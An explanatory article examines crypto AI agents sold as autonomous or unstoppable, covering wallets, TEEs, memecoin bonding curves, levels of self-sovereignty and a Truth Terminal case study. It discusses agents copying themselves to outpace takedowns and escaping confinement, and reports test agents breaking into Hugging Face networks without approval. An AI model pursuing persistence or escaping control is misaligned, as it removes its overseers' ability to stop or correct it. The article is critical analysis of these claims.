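# Crypto AI agents sold as autonomous and unstoppable: how real the autonomy is and what demand for them shows

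## What a crypto AI agent is made of

A crypto AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose its actions, and can spend money on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of accounts and payments that many independent computers keep synchronized, so no single company runs it. From 2024, crypto projects released thousands of these agents. Many posted on social media in the voice of a character, and many had a tradable coin attached. Promoters called the best-known agents autonomous, sovereign or unstoppable, saying that after launch they would run and spend money without their makers, who could no longer overrule them.

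Whether a crypto AI agent is autonomous and unstoppable depends on who controls each of its parts. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it, whether or not they wrote it. Most of the parts are ordinary services that the operator rents.

### The model, the loop and the social media account

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot post a message or make a payment on its own. To build an agent, a developer writes a conventional program that calls the model in a loop. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who deploy crypto agents, summarises this loop as plan, reason, act, observe. On each pass, the program sends the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, which are things the program can do, such as search the web or send a payment. The model replies with a structured request for one of them, and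 the program carries it out. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of such systems, calls this mechanism by its standard name, tool calling.

An agent's personality is also text. Hu and colleagues trace it to a fixed written profile, a store of memories and the agent's interactions with the outside world, while the underlying model stays the same. Anyone who can edit the profile or the memories can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing the model.

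The model usually runs in the data centre of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which charges for every call and can halt the agent by closing the customer's account. Some operators instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on hardware they choose. The agent then no longer depends on a model company, but somebody still has to pay for the hardware.

Most of these agents also have an account on X, formerly Twitter. The account gives the agent an audience, which makes its coin worth trading. But the account belongs to a platform with rules and staff, which is hard to reconcile with claims of decentralisation. A manager at a crypto finance company told Hu and colleagues that the agent as a whole is not really decentralised, because the models are not on a blockchain and the interactions take place on centralised platforms.

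### The wallet and its key

Money on a blockchain is held in accounts, which people in crypto usually call wallets. *Ethereum accounts*, a guide from the Ethereum blockchain project, says that a wallet is strictly the app a person uses to manage an account. Each ordinary wallet has a private key, which is a secret random number. Software calculates the wallet's public address from the key, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the address. To move money, a program signs a transaction with the key, and the network's computers check the signature before accepting the transaction.

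The network accepts only a valid signature from the private key as permission. A web service normally gives its customers credentials with a limited scope and can revoke them later. Algithami likens a private key to a bearer asset, because whoever has it controls the funds. A valid signature doesn't show whether a model chose the payment or a person made it by hand with a copy of the key. When a project announces that its agent "has its own wallet", readers still need to know who else could sign.

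### Smart contracts and secure hardware

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold funds and release them according to its code. On Ethereum such a contract has no private key, so nobody can sign on its behalf, and nobody can alter its code after deployment. It acts only when a transaction from outside reaches it. Every computer that checks the chain repeats the contract's calculations, so contracts suit small calculations and simple rules but not a language model. A developer at a decentralised cloud provider told Hu and colleagues, "You cannot run AI agents on blockchain." The model and its loop have to run on some other machine, which someone owns.

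A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. A private key that never leaves the TEE should therefore be out of the operator's reach. The TEE can also issue a signed statement, called a remote attestation, that lets outsiders check which code it is running.

### The token

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. The tokens around these agents were often memecoins, whose value rests on attention. In the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* of February 2025, staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, said that a memecoin's value comes mainly from market demand and speculation, and that it conveys no right to a business's income, profits or assets. Someone who buys an agent's memecoin therefore does not own part of the agent.

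Creating a token is easy. Pump.fun, a website on the Solana blockchain, opened in January 2024, and by that November its users had created over 3 million tokens, about seven a minute, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). Launching a token costs a few dollars, as Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*. It doesn't require an exchange listing or a first investor, because the token is on sale from the outset at a price set by a formula called a bonding curve.

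Let *x* be the balance of SOL, Solana's currency, on the curve's books and *y* the balance of tokens. Every trade leaves the product *x* × *y* unchanged, and the price of a token is *x* / *y*. In the version that Marino and colleagues studied, each launch starts with *x* at 30 SOL, a notional sum that nobody paid in, and *y* at about 1.073 billion. Someone who spends 1 SOL at the start gets roughly 34 million tokens after fees. As buyers put SOL in and take tokens out, *x* rises, *y* falls and the price climbs. Once they have added 85 SOL, *x* is 115 and the price has risen by a factor of (115/30)², or nearly fifteen. The last of those 85 SOL buys only about 2.4 million tokens. The token then "graduates" to an ordinary trading pool, at a total market value of about $69,000 in the period of the study.

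Early buyers can thus profit only if later ones arrive. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) describes early profit on the curve as a transfer from later buyers. The token's creator has a steadier income. Each purchase or sale carries a 1.25 percent fee, which includes 0.3 percent of the amount traded for the creator, whether the price is rising or falling. An agent with a loud social media account can use this fee to turn attention into revenue.

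### One cycle, step by step

Suppose an operator runs an agent called Magpie, which jokes with followers on X, has a memecoin and keeps some SOL in a wallet. Magpie has offered a small prize for the best joke of the hour.

The cycle starts on a server that the operator rents from a cloud company. Magpie's program runs there and requests new replies from X's computers. The operator pays the rent and whatever X charges for automated access.

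Next the program combines the replies with Magpie's written profile, some stored memories and the list of tools, and sends it all to the model company's data centre. The model running there returns a request to pay 0.1 SOL to the follower who wrote the joke about the bishop. The model company bills the operator by the amount of text sent and returned.

Back on the rented server, the program may check the request against the operator's limits, such as a daily maximum. It then writes the transaction and signs it with the private key. Signing costs almost nothing, but whoever can use the key controls the money. If the key is stored in an ordinary file on the server, the operator can read it and spend Magpie's funds as freely as Magpie can.

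The program sends the signed transaction to the Solana network. Validators, the computers that maintain the chain, check the signature and the balance, move the 0.1 SOL and add the payment to the permanent record. Solana's published fee is 5,000 lamports (five millionths of a SOL) per signature, plus an optional extra for faster handling, for a total of a fraction of a cent. The fee comes out of Magpie's wallet in this example, although Solana allows another account to pay it. The program then reads the result, saves a note to memory, posts its congratulations and begins again.

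Only the validators among these machines belong to a blockchain, and their part of the work costs the least. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running costs into five items: model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, blockchain fees, and waste from failed attempts. An agent supports itself only if its expected revenue over a day or a week at least covers these costs. An ordinary agent depends on a human sponsor, who supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can shut it down by stopping the process. Magpie is an ordinary agent in this sense, even though its followers can watch it "spend its own money" on a public ledger.

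### Why these projects used crypto

Banks verify the identity of the people and companies they open accounts for, and a program has no identity documents to show. Creating an ordinary Ethereum account is free and only requires generating a key. Qu and colleagues see this as the main reason wallets suit agents, since whoever or whatever holds the key controls the account, with no verified human identity behind it. An operator could instead give an agent access to a bank account in the operator's own name. The agent would work just as well for many purposes, but it would be much harder to advertise as independent.

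Payments on a blockchain are also hard to reverse. A bank or card company can undo a fraudulent payment, but no one can undo a finalised transaction on a public chain. This appealed to promoters because nobody could claw back what an agent had received or paid out. It also makes mistakes permanent. Language models misread instructions and can be tricked, and if Magpie's model had picked the wrong address in the example above, nothing in the cycle would have recovered the 0.1 SOL. Algithami treats the combination of an unpredictable decision-maker and an irreversible ledger as the field's central danger.

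This finality has limits because many agent payments use stablecoins, tokens that hold a steady value against the dollar. The main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze these tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, points this out in its account of x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website a few cents per request, overwhelmingly in stablecoins. A company can therefore cut an agent off from savings it keeps in these tokens.

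A token could also raise money. A start-up takes months to find and persuade investors, but an agent's operator, or the agent's own software, could launch a token in seconds and have strangers buying it the same day. Very few launches got far. Marino and colleagues found that of the 655,770 tokens Pump.fun users created in September 2025, 4,338 graduated, about one in 150. Gafarov recorded 200,443 launches in 88 hours in late September 2026, about 38 a minute, and more than half of those with complete records never held over 1 SOL. An agent with a following gave people a reason to look at its token, which most of these tokens lacked.

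Allen and colleagues describe crypto as a movement that prizes building without permission and distrusts intermediaries, so its followers were ready to like the idea of an agent that nobody controls. They also say that many projects in the field are "decentralized in name only". They think the practical case for crypto as the payment system for agents is unproven, because its advocates have shown that it works but have yet to show with numbers that it beats the centralised alternatives.

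### Outline of events, 2024 to 2026

- **June 2024.** Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey, makes its debut on Twitter, on 17 June by Hu and colleagues' dating. Fans later launch a memecoin, GOAT, around it.
- **Late 2024.** ElizaOS, free software for running agents with wallets and social media accounts, spreads quickly. Launch platforms such as Virtuals Protocol let people with little programming skill create an agent together with a token.
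- **November 2024.** Freysa goes live: an agent that guards a pool of money while members of the public pay to try to talk it into handing the pool over.
- **December 2024.** Spore.fun starts an experiment in which agents built on ElizaOS run inside TEEs, issue their own tokens through Pump.fun and can "breed" new agents.
- **2026.** Conway Research publishes Automaton, an agent that is supposed to earn its own running costs. Its slogan, which COAI Research's *Position* reproduces, is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."
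- **June 2026.** The crypto exchange Coinbase introduces a service through which AI assistants can trade and move money, as Riley (2026) reports in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*.
- **August 2026.** *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent whose neural network is computed from its private key, so that a program on Solana can reject an impostor. The operator scripted all four of the rejections tested on the blockchain.

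## What "autonomous", "sovereign" and "unstoppable" mean

AI researchers and blockchain engineers mean different things by "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on what it perceives and has learned, rather than just following fixed rules. A smart contract only follows fixed rules, but blockchain engineers call it autonomous because it is very hard for outsiders to tamper with, censor or shut down. Someone who reads that a crypto agent is autonomous can easily assume that it is autonomous in both senses.

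### What a wallet adds

Allen and colleagues call the two senses intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to decide what to do without step-by-step human direction. Execution autonomy is the ability to keep running when the operator or others want the system stopped. They think modern AI agents already have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. That doesn't give an agent execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the server that even a very capable agent runs on.

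The distinction is meant to correct a common claim, that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. A wallet adds automation by letting the program trade and pay without a human approving each step. It adds no intelligence autonomy, because it does not improve the model's judgment, and no execution autonomy, because it does not make the server harder to switch off. Magpie, the joke-telling agent, could send its 0.1 SOL while its operator slept, but the operator could still delete the agent.

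Automation does not require a blockchain, because programs can also make payments through conventional financial companies. Allen and colleagues do accept the narrower claim that a public blockchain can process a program's payment on the same terms as a person's and makes payments hard for anyone to block. These advantages apply to payments and do not keep an agent running when its server is off.

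Formal descriptions of these agents can miss the distinction. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, labels every agent in its model assistive, semi-autonomous or autonomous. The model also records an agent's identity, keys, capabilities and underlying AI, and a separate rule determines which transactions it may submit. The model does not record who can switch the agent off. An agent could therefore be labelled autonomous while running on a rented server that its operator can quickly shut down.

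Xia and colleagues also observe that each generation of blockchain automation, from fixed scripts to language-model agents, can do more than the last but is harder to verify. Engineers can prove that a simple rule-based bot meets its specification, but current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Making a language-model agent hard to stop therefore makes it hard to halt behaviour that nobody could verify in advance.

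### Sovereignty

"Sovereign" is a stronger term than "autonomous". In their glossary, Hu and colleagues define an autonomous agent as one that pursues its goals without continuous human oversight, though a higher power may still be able to take control of it. A sovereign agent manages its own resources and behaviour in a setting where no higher power can override its decisions. By these definitions, an agent on an ordinary cloud server is at most autonomous, because its owner can halt it, and so can the company that provides its model, just by retiring the service the agent calls.

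In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026), two of the three researchers, later narrowed the term to "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". They call this negative sovereignty because it consists only of resistance to termination and involves no right to rule anyone. The word "unilateral" allows for the possibility that several parties could stop the system together. The definition also concerns only the agent's existence, whereas the 2025 glossary concerned its decisions. If a developer cannot switch an agent off but can still rewrite its prompt, the agent meets the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one. The difference matters to token holders because whoever edits the prompt can steer what the agent promotes and whom it pays.

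Hu and Rong trace an agent's sovereignty to the infrastructure under it. They describe six layers: cables and data centres, the internet's protocols, the blockchain, a marketplace where independent owners rent out hardware, the TEE, and the agent itself. They call these layers' ability to resist intervention or collapse "infrastructural hardness". The same software can have no sovereignty on a company's cloud and some inside a TEE on independently owned machines, however sophisticated the AI is. They add that an agent remains vulnerable to failure at any layer. If an agent's only model supplier closes its account, a locked key and an unalterable contract are of little use to it.

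Promoters use "sovereign" more loosely. Sigil, who created Automaton, defines an automaton as a "sovereign AI agent with write access to the real world" and says it needs no human operator. On the same page, Sigil reports buying more physical servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. Whoever owns those servers can presumably turn them off, so an automaton running there is not sovereign in either sense above.

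On 17 February 2026, according to the crypto news and data site CryptoRank, Sigil announced Automaton, an AI it said earns money, improves itself and copies itself "without a human". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied two days later that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He was objecting to the goal of an AI that runs without humans, so his criticism would apply even if Automaton did everything Sigil claimed.

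### "Unstoppable"

Allen and colleagues define unstoppable autonomous agents as autonomous agents that nobody can shut down. Such agents may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require them. They think one could arise either because someone releases an agent meant to persist, or because an agent built to serve customers escapes the environment that confines it and copies itself elsewhere.

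No program could literally meet this definition, since every computer needs electricity. When Allen and colleagues ask how people might shut such agents down, they describe infrastructure on which "no single party has the authority or ability to intervene". This condition is close to Hu and Rong's. It is weaker than "unstoppable", but it can be checked against evidence.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, says that AI makes an agent autonomous, while permissionless computing, which anyone can buy without an account or approval, makes it unstoppable. Promotional material often presents evidence that an agent is autonomous as if it showed that the agent is unstoppable. For example, a surprising post or a clever trade may show that the model made a choice, but it doesn't show who owns the computer running the model.

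Disobedience doesn't show that an agent is sovereign either. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test reached the open internet and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. Their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers, and staff could have shut them down as a last resort. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay about the incident, therefore classes the agents as rogue but not sovereign. The essay also allows for a sovereign agent that isn't rogue, one that pays its own costs, has no owner and obeys the law.

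### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign agent combines several of these ideas. Such an agent performs tasks without real-time human oversight (operational independence). It obtains and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed human sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between providers' machines, so it is hard for any single actor to shut down (persistence). It can change its strategies or tools when conditions change (adaptive capability).

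The list does not include an agent's ability to choose its own goals. Hyperdimensional summarises operational independence as an AI's ability to decide what it wants to do, but Qu and colleagues analyse only agents that pursue an objective set by the developer and never rewrite it. A self-sovereign agent in their sense could do nothing but earn money for the person who launched it.

Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent's copies could hold money. Each copy may keep its own wallet, all of them may share one wallet with the developer, or each may keep its own wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus as a kind of tax. A developer can hobble every copy by emptying the shared wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since they give people a reason to build the agents.

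The four properties also form a series of levels, which Magpie can illustrate. Magpie started at Level 1, which is an ordinary agent with a human sponsor.

At Level 2, Magpie would control its own funds, buy its own model calls and server time, and take in enough money to pay for them. The hosting company could still shut down the server, however much money Magpie had.

At Level 3, Magpie could rent a new server, transfer its keys, memories and rules there, and resume work without human help. Closing one server would then not be enough to stop it, because it would persist through successive copies.

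At Level 4, Magpie could also rewrite its own code and strategy, test the changes, and undo the ones that failed. If X changed its rules or the memecoin stopped producing income, Magpie could look for another way to fund itself. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach" because the developer could walk away. In April 2026, they wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet.

### The two thresholds

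Level 2 begins when expected revenue at least covers operating cost:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(op) = *C*(inf) + *C*(tool) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(tx) + *C*(retry)

*R* is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[*R*] is its expected value, the average of the possible revenues, weighted by their probabilities. *C*(op) is the agent's operating cost over the same period, the sum of what it spends on model calls (inf), tools, cloud servers, transaction fees (tx) and retries.

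An agent that meets this condition needs no subsidy, on average, over that period. Whether an agent meets it depends heavily on the period chosen, because fees from the week of a token launch might be many times that week's costs and then stop.

An agent can also go broke through bad luck even if its average revenue exceeds its costs. Suppose an agent costs $60 a week to run and has a one-in-ten chance each week of earning $700. Its expected revenue is $70 a week, so it passes, but if it starts with $120 in savings, it has an 81 percent chance of being broke after two weeks.

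The formula counts all revenue alike, whether it comes from customers, donors or people betting on a memecoin. Qu and colleagues note that most crypto agents so far have relied on a single source of revenue, usually issuing a memecoin, which leaves them fragile. The costs don't include wages, so the time a developer spends every evening fixing a "self-funding" agent isn't counted, although the definition of a self-sovereign agent rules out ongoing human participation.

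A surplus also doesn't show who controls the money, since an operator with a copy of the private key can take all of it. An agent that fails the test can keep running on donations, and may outlast a profitable one. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), another speculative design, treats an agent's income and spending as a "digital metabolism" and points out that an agent that runs out of money is only bankrupt, which anyone can reverse by sending it more.

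For Level 3, Qu and colleagues require new copies to appear faster than others remove them:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The left side is the rate at which working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which takedowns succeed. A copy that starts but cannot pay, reach a model or use its keys does not count as working. While the condition holds, the number of copies tends to grow, and shutting down one server won't end the lineage.

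Even then, survival depends on chance. Suppose each copy produces new ones at rate λ and disappears at rate μ, independently of the others. If λ is greater than μ, the chance that a lineage starting with *n* copies eventually dies out is (μ/λ)^*n*. If λ is twice μ, that chance is 50 percent for a lineage that starts with one copy and less than one in a thousand for a lineage that starts with ten.

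This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that copies of an agent are removed independently of each other. Copies are likely to share code, and they may share a wallet or a model supplier. If a company bans every account showing the same pattern, it removes them all at once, and the rate measured last month no longer predicts what will happen. Defenders also tend to try harder once they notice a problem.

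An agent also meets the condition if nobody is trying to remove it, because the takedown rate is then zero and a single new copy is enough. Survival is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist removal if no one has tried to remove it. In the tests that Allen and colleagues cite, current models did not complete the whole process of copying themselves onto outside servers, and identity checks were a particular obstacle.

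### Hard cases

A **Bitcoin node** is a computer that stores Bitcoin's record and checks new entries. It has no intelligence autonomy. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly notes that a Bitcoin miner, a computer that adds new blocks of transactions, follows a protocol, whereas an AI agent may revise its plan, interpret language and choose whom to deal with. The node also has almost no execution autonomy, because its owner can unplug it, but the network would keep running on thousands of other nodes. Hu and Rong allow for a system like this, which follows rigid rules and is still highly sovereign. A promoter can therefore truthfully call a blockchain unstoppable even when the agent that uses it runs on one rented server that can be shut down.

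People have also overridden the network by acting together. Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, describes a 2013 incident in which Bitcoin's record split in two because a new block was valid under version 0.8 of the software but invalid under version 0.7. Most mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power, had upgraded and followed one branch, while most users had not and followed the other. No single party could force a switch, but the pool operators met in an online chat and agreed to move to the users' branch, which overtook its rival after six hours.

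Buterin still classed Bitcoin as autonomous, though imperfectly so, because its community normally regards such collusion as a fault. That criterion is based on what people consider legitimate, not on what they are able to do.

A bot that posts a prewritten joke every hour is only automated. It may run for years untouched, but its author made every choice in advance and can stop it at will. If the author connects a language model to write the jokes, the bot gains some intelligence autonomy over its wording. Adding a wallet lets it make payments too. With both additions, it resembles many of the agents that crypto projects released from 2024 on, and its author can still stop it just as easily.

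A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network. In 2014, Buterin chose a computer virus that spreads this way as his example of an existing autonomous agent, because it can run without any human even knowing it exists. A worm can pass the replication test without earning anything, since it steals its computing power. It therefore doesn't follow the order of Qu and colleagues' ladder, on which an agent pays for itself before it replicates. A worm has a good deal of execution autonomy but very little intelligence, and it needs neither a token nor a wallet.

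Buterin's harmless counterpart was a cloud service that rents more servers as its profits grow and installs itself on them. The simplest version could rent only from a fixed list of companies. A better one would find new companies through search engines, and a later one would upgrade its own software, which is much of what Qu and colleagues now call Level 4. He also warned that an unscrupulous hosting company could find the program's copies and replace them with ones that cheat.

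If an operator pays a year's server rent and model fees in advance, starts an agent and dies without leaving anyone the passwords, nobody directs the agent anymore. The hosting company can still stop it, and probably will when the rent runs out. The agent does not have resource autonomy because it still depends on the operator's money. A stranger could keep it running by paying the bill, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* suggests for agents on blockchains. From outside, a neglected agent can look just like an independent one until somebody complains to the host.

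**An operator may promise not to stop an agent** and announce that it is free, but keep the passwords. The promise may well discourage the operator from interfering, particularly if token holders would sell at the first sign of it, but the operator still can. A court could order the operator to shut the agent down, and a thief who stole the passwords would not be bound by the promise. In the terms of Hu and colleagues, the agent is autonomous but not sovereign, because a higher power remains and has chosen not to intervene. To go further, the operator would have to give up the ability to intervene, for instance by having the agent generate its keys inside a TEE from which nobody can extract them. Outsiders would then need evidence that this had happened, because an operator could make the same announcement without doing it.

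### Five questions to ask of any agent

The definitions differ in some details but depend on the same few facts. Most of the questions below are about who *can* do something, because an operator who has never interfered with an agent may still be able to.

1. **Who chooses the words?** A model may write and publish every post by itself, or a person may pick from its drafts, edit them or write them outright. Followers see only the finished post, so they cannot tell from the feed. Magpie's model chooses its words, within a profile that the operator wrote.

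2. **Who can move the money?** This means everyone who has the private key or a copy of it, along with any company that can freeze the tokens in the wallet. For Magpie, that includes the operator.

3. **Who can change the code or prompt?** An agent that nobody can switch off is still under someone's control if that person can rewrite its instructions or memories. Automatic updates count, since whoever publishes the update changes the agent.

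4. **Who can stop the process?** The operator and the hosting company are the usual candidates. It matters whether one of them can act alone or several would have to agree, and whether stopping one copy leaves others running.

5. **Who can withdraw something it needs?** Some of the people with this power may never have heard of the agent. Magpie would fall silent if the model company closed its account, and it would lose its audience if X did.

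## Truth Terminal: who chose the words and who held the money

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, became known in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, made it. Its posts mixed obscene jokes with remarks about its own existence and sermons for an invented religion. Someone turned one of the jokes into a memecoin called GOAT, and traders sent the bot nearly two million tokens, which were worth a million dollars ten days after the launch. Squiffs described the account as controlled entirely by artificial intelligence in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. But Ayrey has said he chose among the model's outputs and managed its wallet.

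### The Infinite Backrooms and the training text

Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms on 19 March 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. In the project, two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other endlessly, starting from prompts he wrote. One copy started with ideas about self-awareness and consciousness while the other played a computer, Pirate Wires reported in a March 2025 profile of Ayrey. According to *Truth Terminal*, a chronology posted on LessWrong, the prompt also told the models that they were in a safe environment and that Ayrey would step in if things became dangerous, but he never did. The chronology originally stated that he had also retrained Claude, but a correction below it explains that he only gave it long, strange prompts.

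In one conversation the two copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene image that people shared on the early web to shock each other. Ayrey thought the idea would spread, and in April he published a mock-academic paper about it, written with another copy of Claude. He told Pirate Wires that about a third of some 9,000 conversations had converged on Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. The religion that made the project famous was therefore far from the models' usual theme, and Ayrey was the one who picked it out.

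He then fine-tuned a model, meaning he trained an existing one further on a chosen body of text. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, identifies the model as Llama 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and describes the text as Ayrey's conversations with a version of Claude that he had coaxed out of its usual restraint. The LessWrong chronology instead lists about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms conversations, plus the paper. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, quotes Ayrey's own estimate of "maybe 500 megabytes". These two figures are hard to reconcile, because the conversations would have to average about a megabyte each, roughly the length of a long novel, and few chat logs are that long. In every version, Ayrey wrote or selected the training text.

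Ayrey had meant to make a copy of himself, curious and reflective, that could talk to Claude all day. But a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests, many of them for something crude, and the model learned to imitate him at his most provocative. Pirate Wires dates this to July 2024, but the account was already posting on 17 June.

The LessWrong chronology calls Truth Terminal a sleeper agent, a model trained to have a behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it. The evidence is that the account posted nothing about goatse in its first three weeks. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on the forum 4chan, and late that night it used the words "shit" and "goat" for the first time. On 8 July a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". Three hours later it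 mentioned goatse for the first time, and the subject became its stated purpose.

This could happen without a hidden trigger because the training text was full of the subject. Any conversation that came close to it could bring it up, and once it appeared in the bot's recent posts, it was likely to come up again. Ayrey may also have passed over posts about goatse during those three weeks, which the feed wouldn't show because it contains only published posts.

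### From the model to a post

The model posted by typing a command and the text of the post into a simulated computer terminal, and a program sent the text to X. The terminal text included a reminder, in capitals, that the model sometimes got stuck on one train of thought and should always return to Twitter. So even when nobody asked the bot for anything, it had a written instruction to keep posting.

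A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and draws from them, so running it twice from the same point can produce two different continuations, or branches. Ayrey told Agnew, "I select branches on this", and described finding the salient parts and working his way towards novelty.

Most of the dated statements about Ayrey's role come from about ten days in October 2024, and they conflict. In mid-October, Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* reported Ayrey as saying that he had the account's log-ins but did not post to it. It also reported that he had deleted only two posts, both of the goatse image, and was monitoring the bot in real time to reinforce its learning. On 20 October, X users attached a correction to a post about the bot, saying that the bot wrote its own content and its creator curated and posted it (Birdwatch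 Archive, 2024). The next day Ayrey insisted that the bot wrote its tweets without his intervention, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved the tweets for posting. On 25 October, Lazar wrote that the bot could post anything, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to.

These reports conflict less if we separate four things Ayrey might have done: choosing among outputs, editing them, prompting for them and pressing "post".

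Ayrey did choose among the bot's outputs. He told Agnew so, and Squiffs quotes a remark from the days after GOAT's launch that only makes sense if he was looking at several possible outputs at once. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," Ayrey wrote, adding that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. The remark also shows that his choice was limited. Traders had filled the bot's incoming messages with their tokens, and when every branch promoted a coin, he could only pick one of them or post nothing.

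Nobody has shown that he edited the AI's wording. Even the X users' correction and the Blockworks timeline, the two accounts that give him the largest part in posting, credit the wording to the AI. However, choosing between continuations partway through a text can come close to editing it. Someone who picks one of four continuations at five points in a post can greatly change what it says without typing anything, because those choices select one of 1,024 possible posts.

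The case that Ayrey, the bot's maker, prompted it rests mainly on the LessWrong chronology's times for the night GOAT launched. At 10:11 pm on 10 October the bot posted about an imaginary species, Goatseus Maximus. At 11:17 pm an X user sent it a link to a new token of that name. At 1:16 am Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy some. Twelve minutes later it said yes, in what was its most valuable post. Ayrey's question didn't dictate the answer, and traders were also pressing the bot for one. But The Information's report that the bot hyped the token "unprompted" by Ayrey is hard to reconcile with those times.

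Who pressed "post" is the least certain of the four. Ayrey deleted two posts after they went out. He would have had little reason to do so if he had approved every post in advance, so some probably appeared before he had judged them. Most likely, the program posted and Ayrey chose which messages it answered, steered some of the branches and held back what he disliked. If so, he could truthfully say that he did not post to the account, and Blockworks could reasonably say that he approved what appeared there.

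Ayrey increased the filtering after the boom. He built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts after it posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. In March 2025 he still spoke of "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". Nothing in these accounts suggests that he gave up the power to withhold a post.

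### Andreessen's grant

The bot's first money came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z. Ayrey had posted an image of the bot's output about what it would do with $5 million. Andreessen saw it, posted "FREE Truth Terminal" on 8 July 2024 and began negotiating with the bot in public. The bot's replies included requests for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case somebody locked it up, and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen offered an unconditional $50,000 and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin.

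Blockworks openly guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other accounts were competing for its attention. Pirate Wires reports that Andreessen was among the bot's first few dozen followers, which would explain the contact without any nudging.

According to the LessWrong chronology, the money went to Ayrey's wallet. Ettinger found no sign of how, if at all, the bot interacted with the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of others. A model that could not sign transactions could not have made those transfers.

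### Who made GOAT, and when it peaked

A person, not Truth Terminal, created the GOAT token. Lazar writes that nobody knows who it was, and Blockworks, The Information and Pirate Wires also credit an unnamed human. The bot supplied the name about an hour before the link to the token appeared, and its endorsement later that night sent the price up. The viral post that brought the story to a wide audience in mid-October claimed that the AI had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million, and some later accounts, including research papers, wrongly say that the bot issued the token.

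It is unclear whether Ayrey was the anonymous creator. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar, and the bot had pitched a token of its own to Andreessen in July. But Ayrey's disclosed stake was small. He reported holding 1.25 million GOAT, all of it gifts and none of it traded, and the bot's wallet held about 1.93 million. Together that is about 0.3 percent of the roughly one billion tokens, which matches Blockworks' calculation. A creator who had planned the whole thing could have bought far more at the start, when all the tokens together were worth $4,000 by Squiffs' figures. Ayrey could have bought more through other wallets, though, and the public ledger would not show his name.

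GOAT's price rose in stages, and reports of its "peak" refer to different stages. On 20 October 2024 it reached $0.52, which made the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth a million dollars. It then dropped sharply when somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. By 25 October it had touched $0.85, a market value of almost $900 million, and slipped back to about $0.70. Pirate Wires puts the highest market value at $1.3 billion, or roughly $1.30 a token. That high must have come after 25 October, so accounts that date the peak to October are describing an earlier one.

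### What the wallet held

Most of the bot's wealth came from tokens that people sent it. A user had asked it for a Solana address, and it replied with one. Anyone can send tokens to a public address without the owner's consent. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that by late October the wallet contained more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless. The senders were advertising their tokens cheaply, since thousands of traders were watching the wallet and would see the name of whatever arrived.

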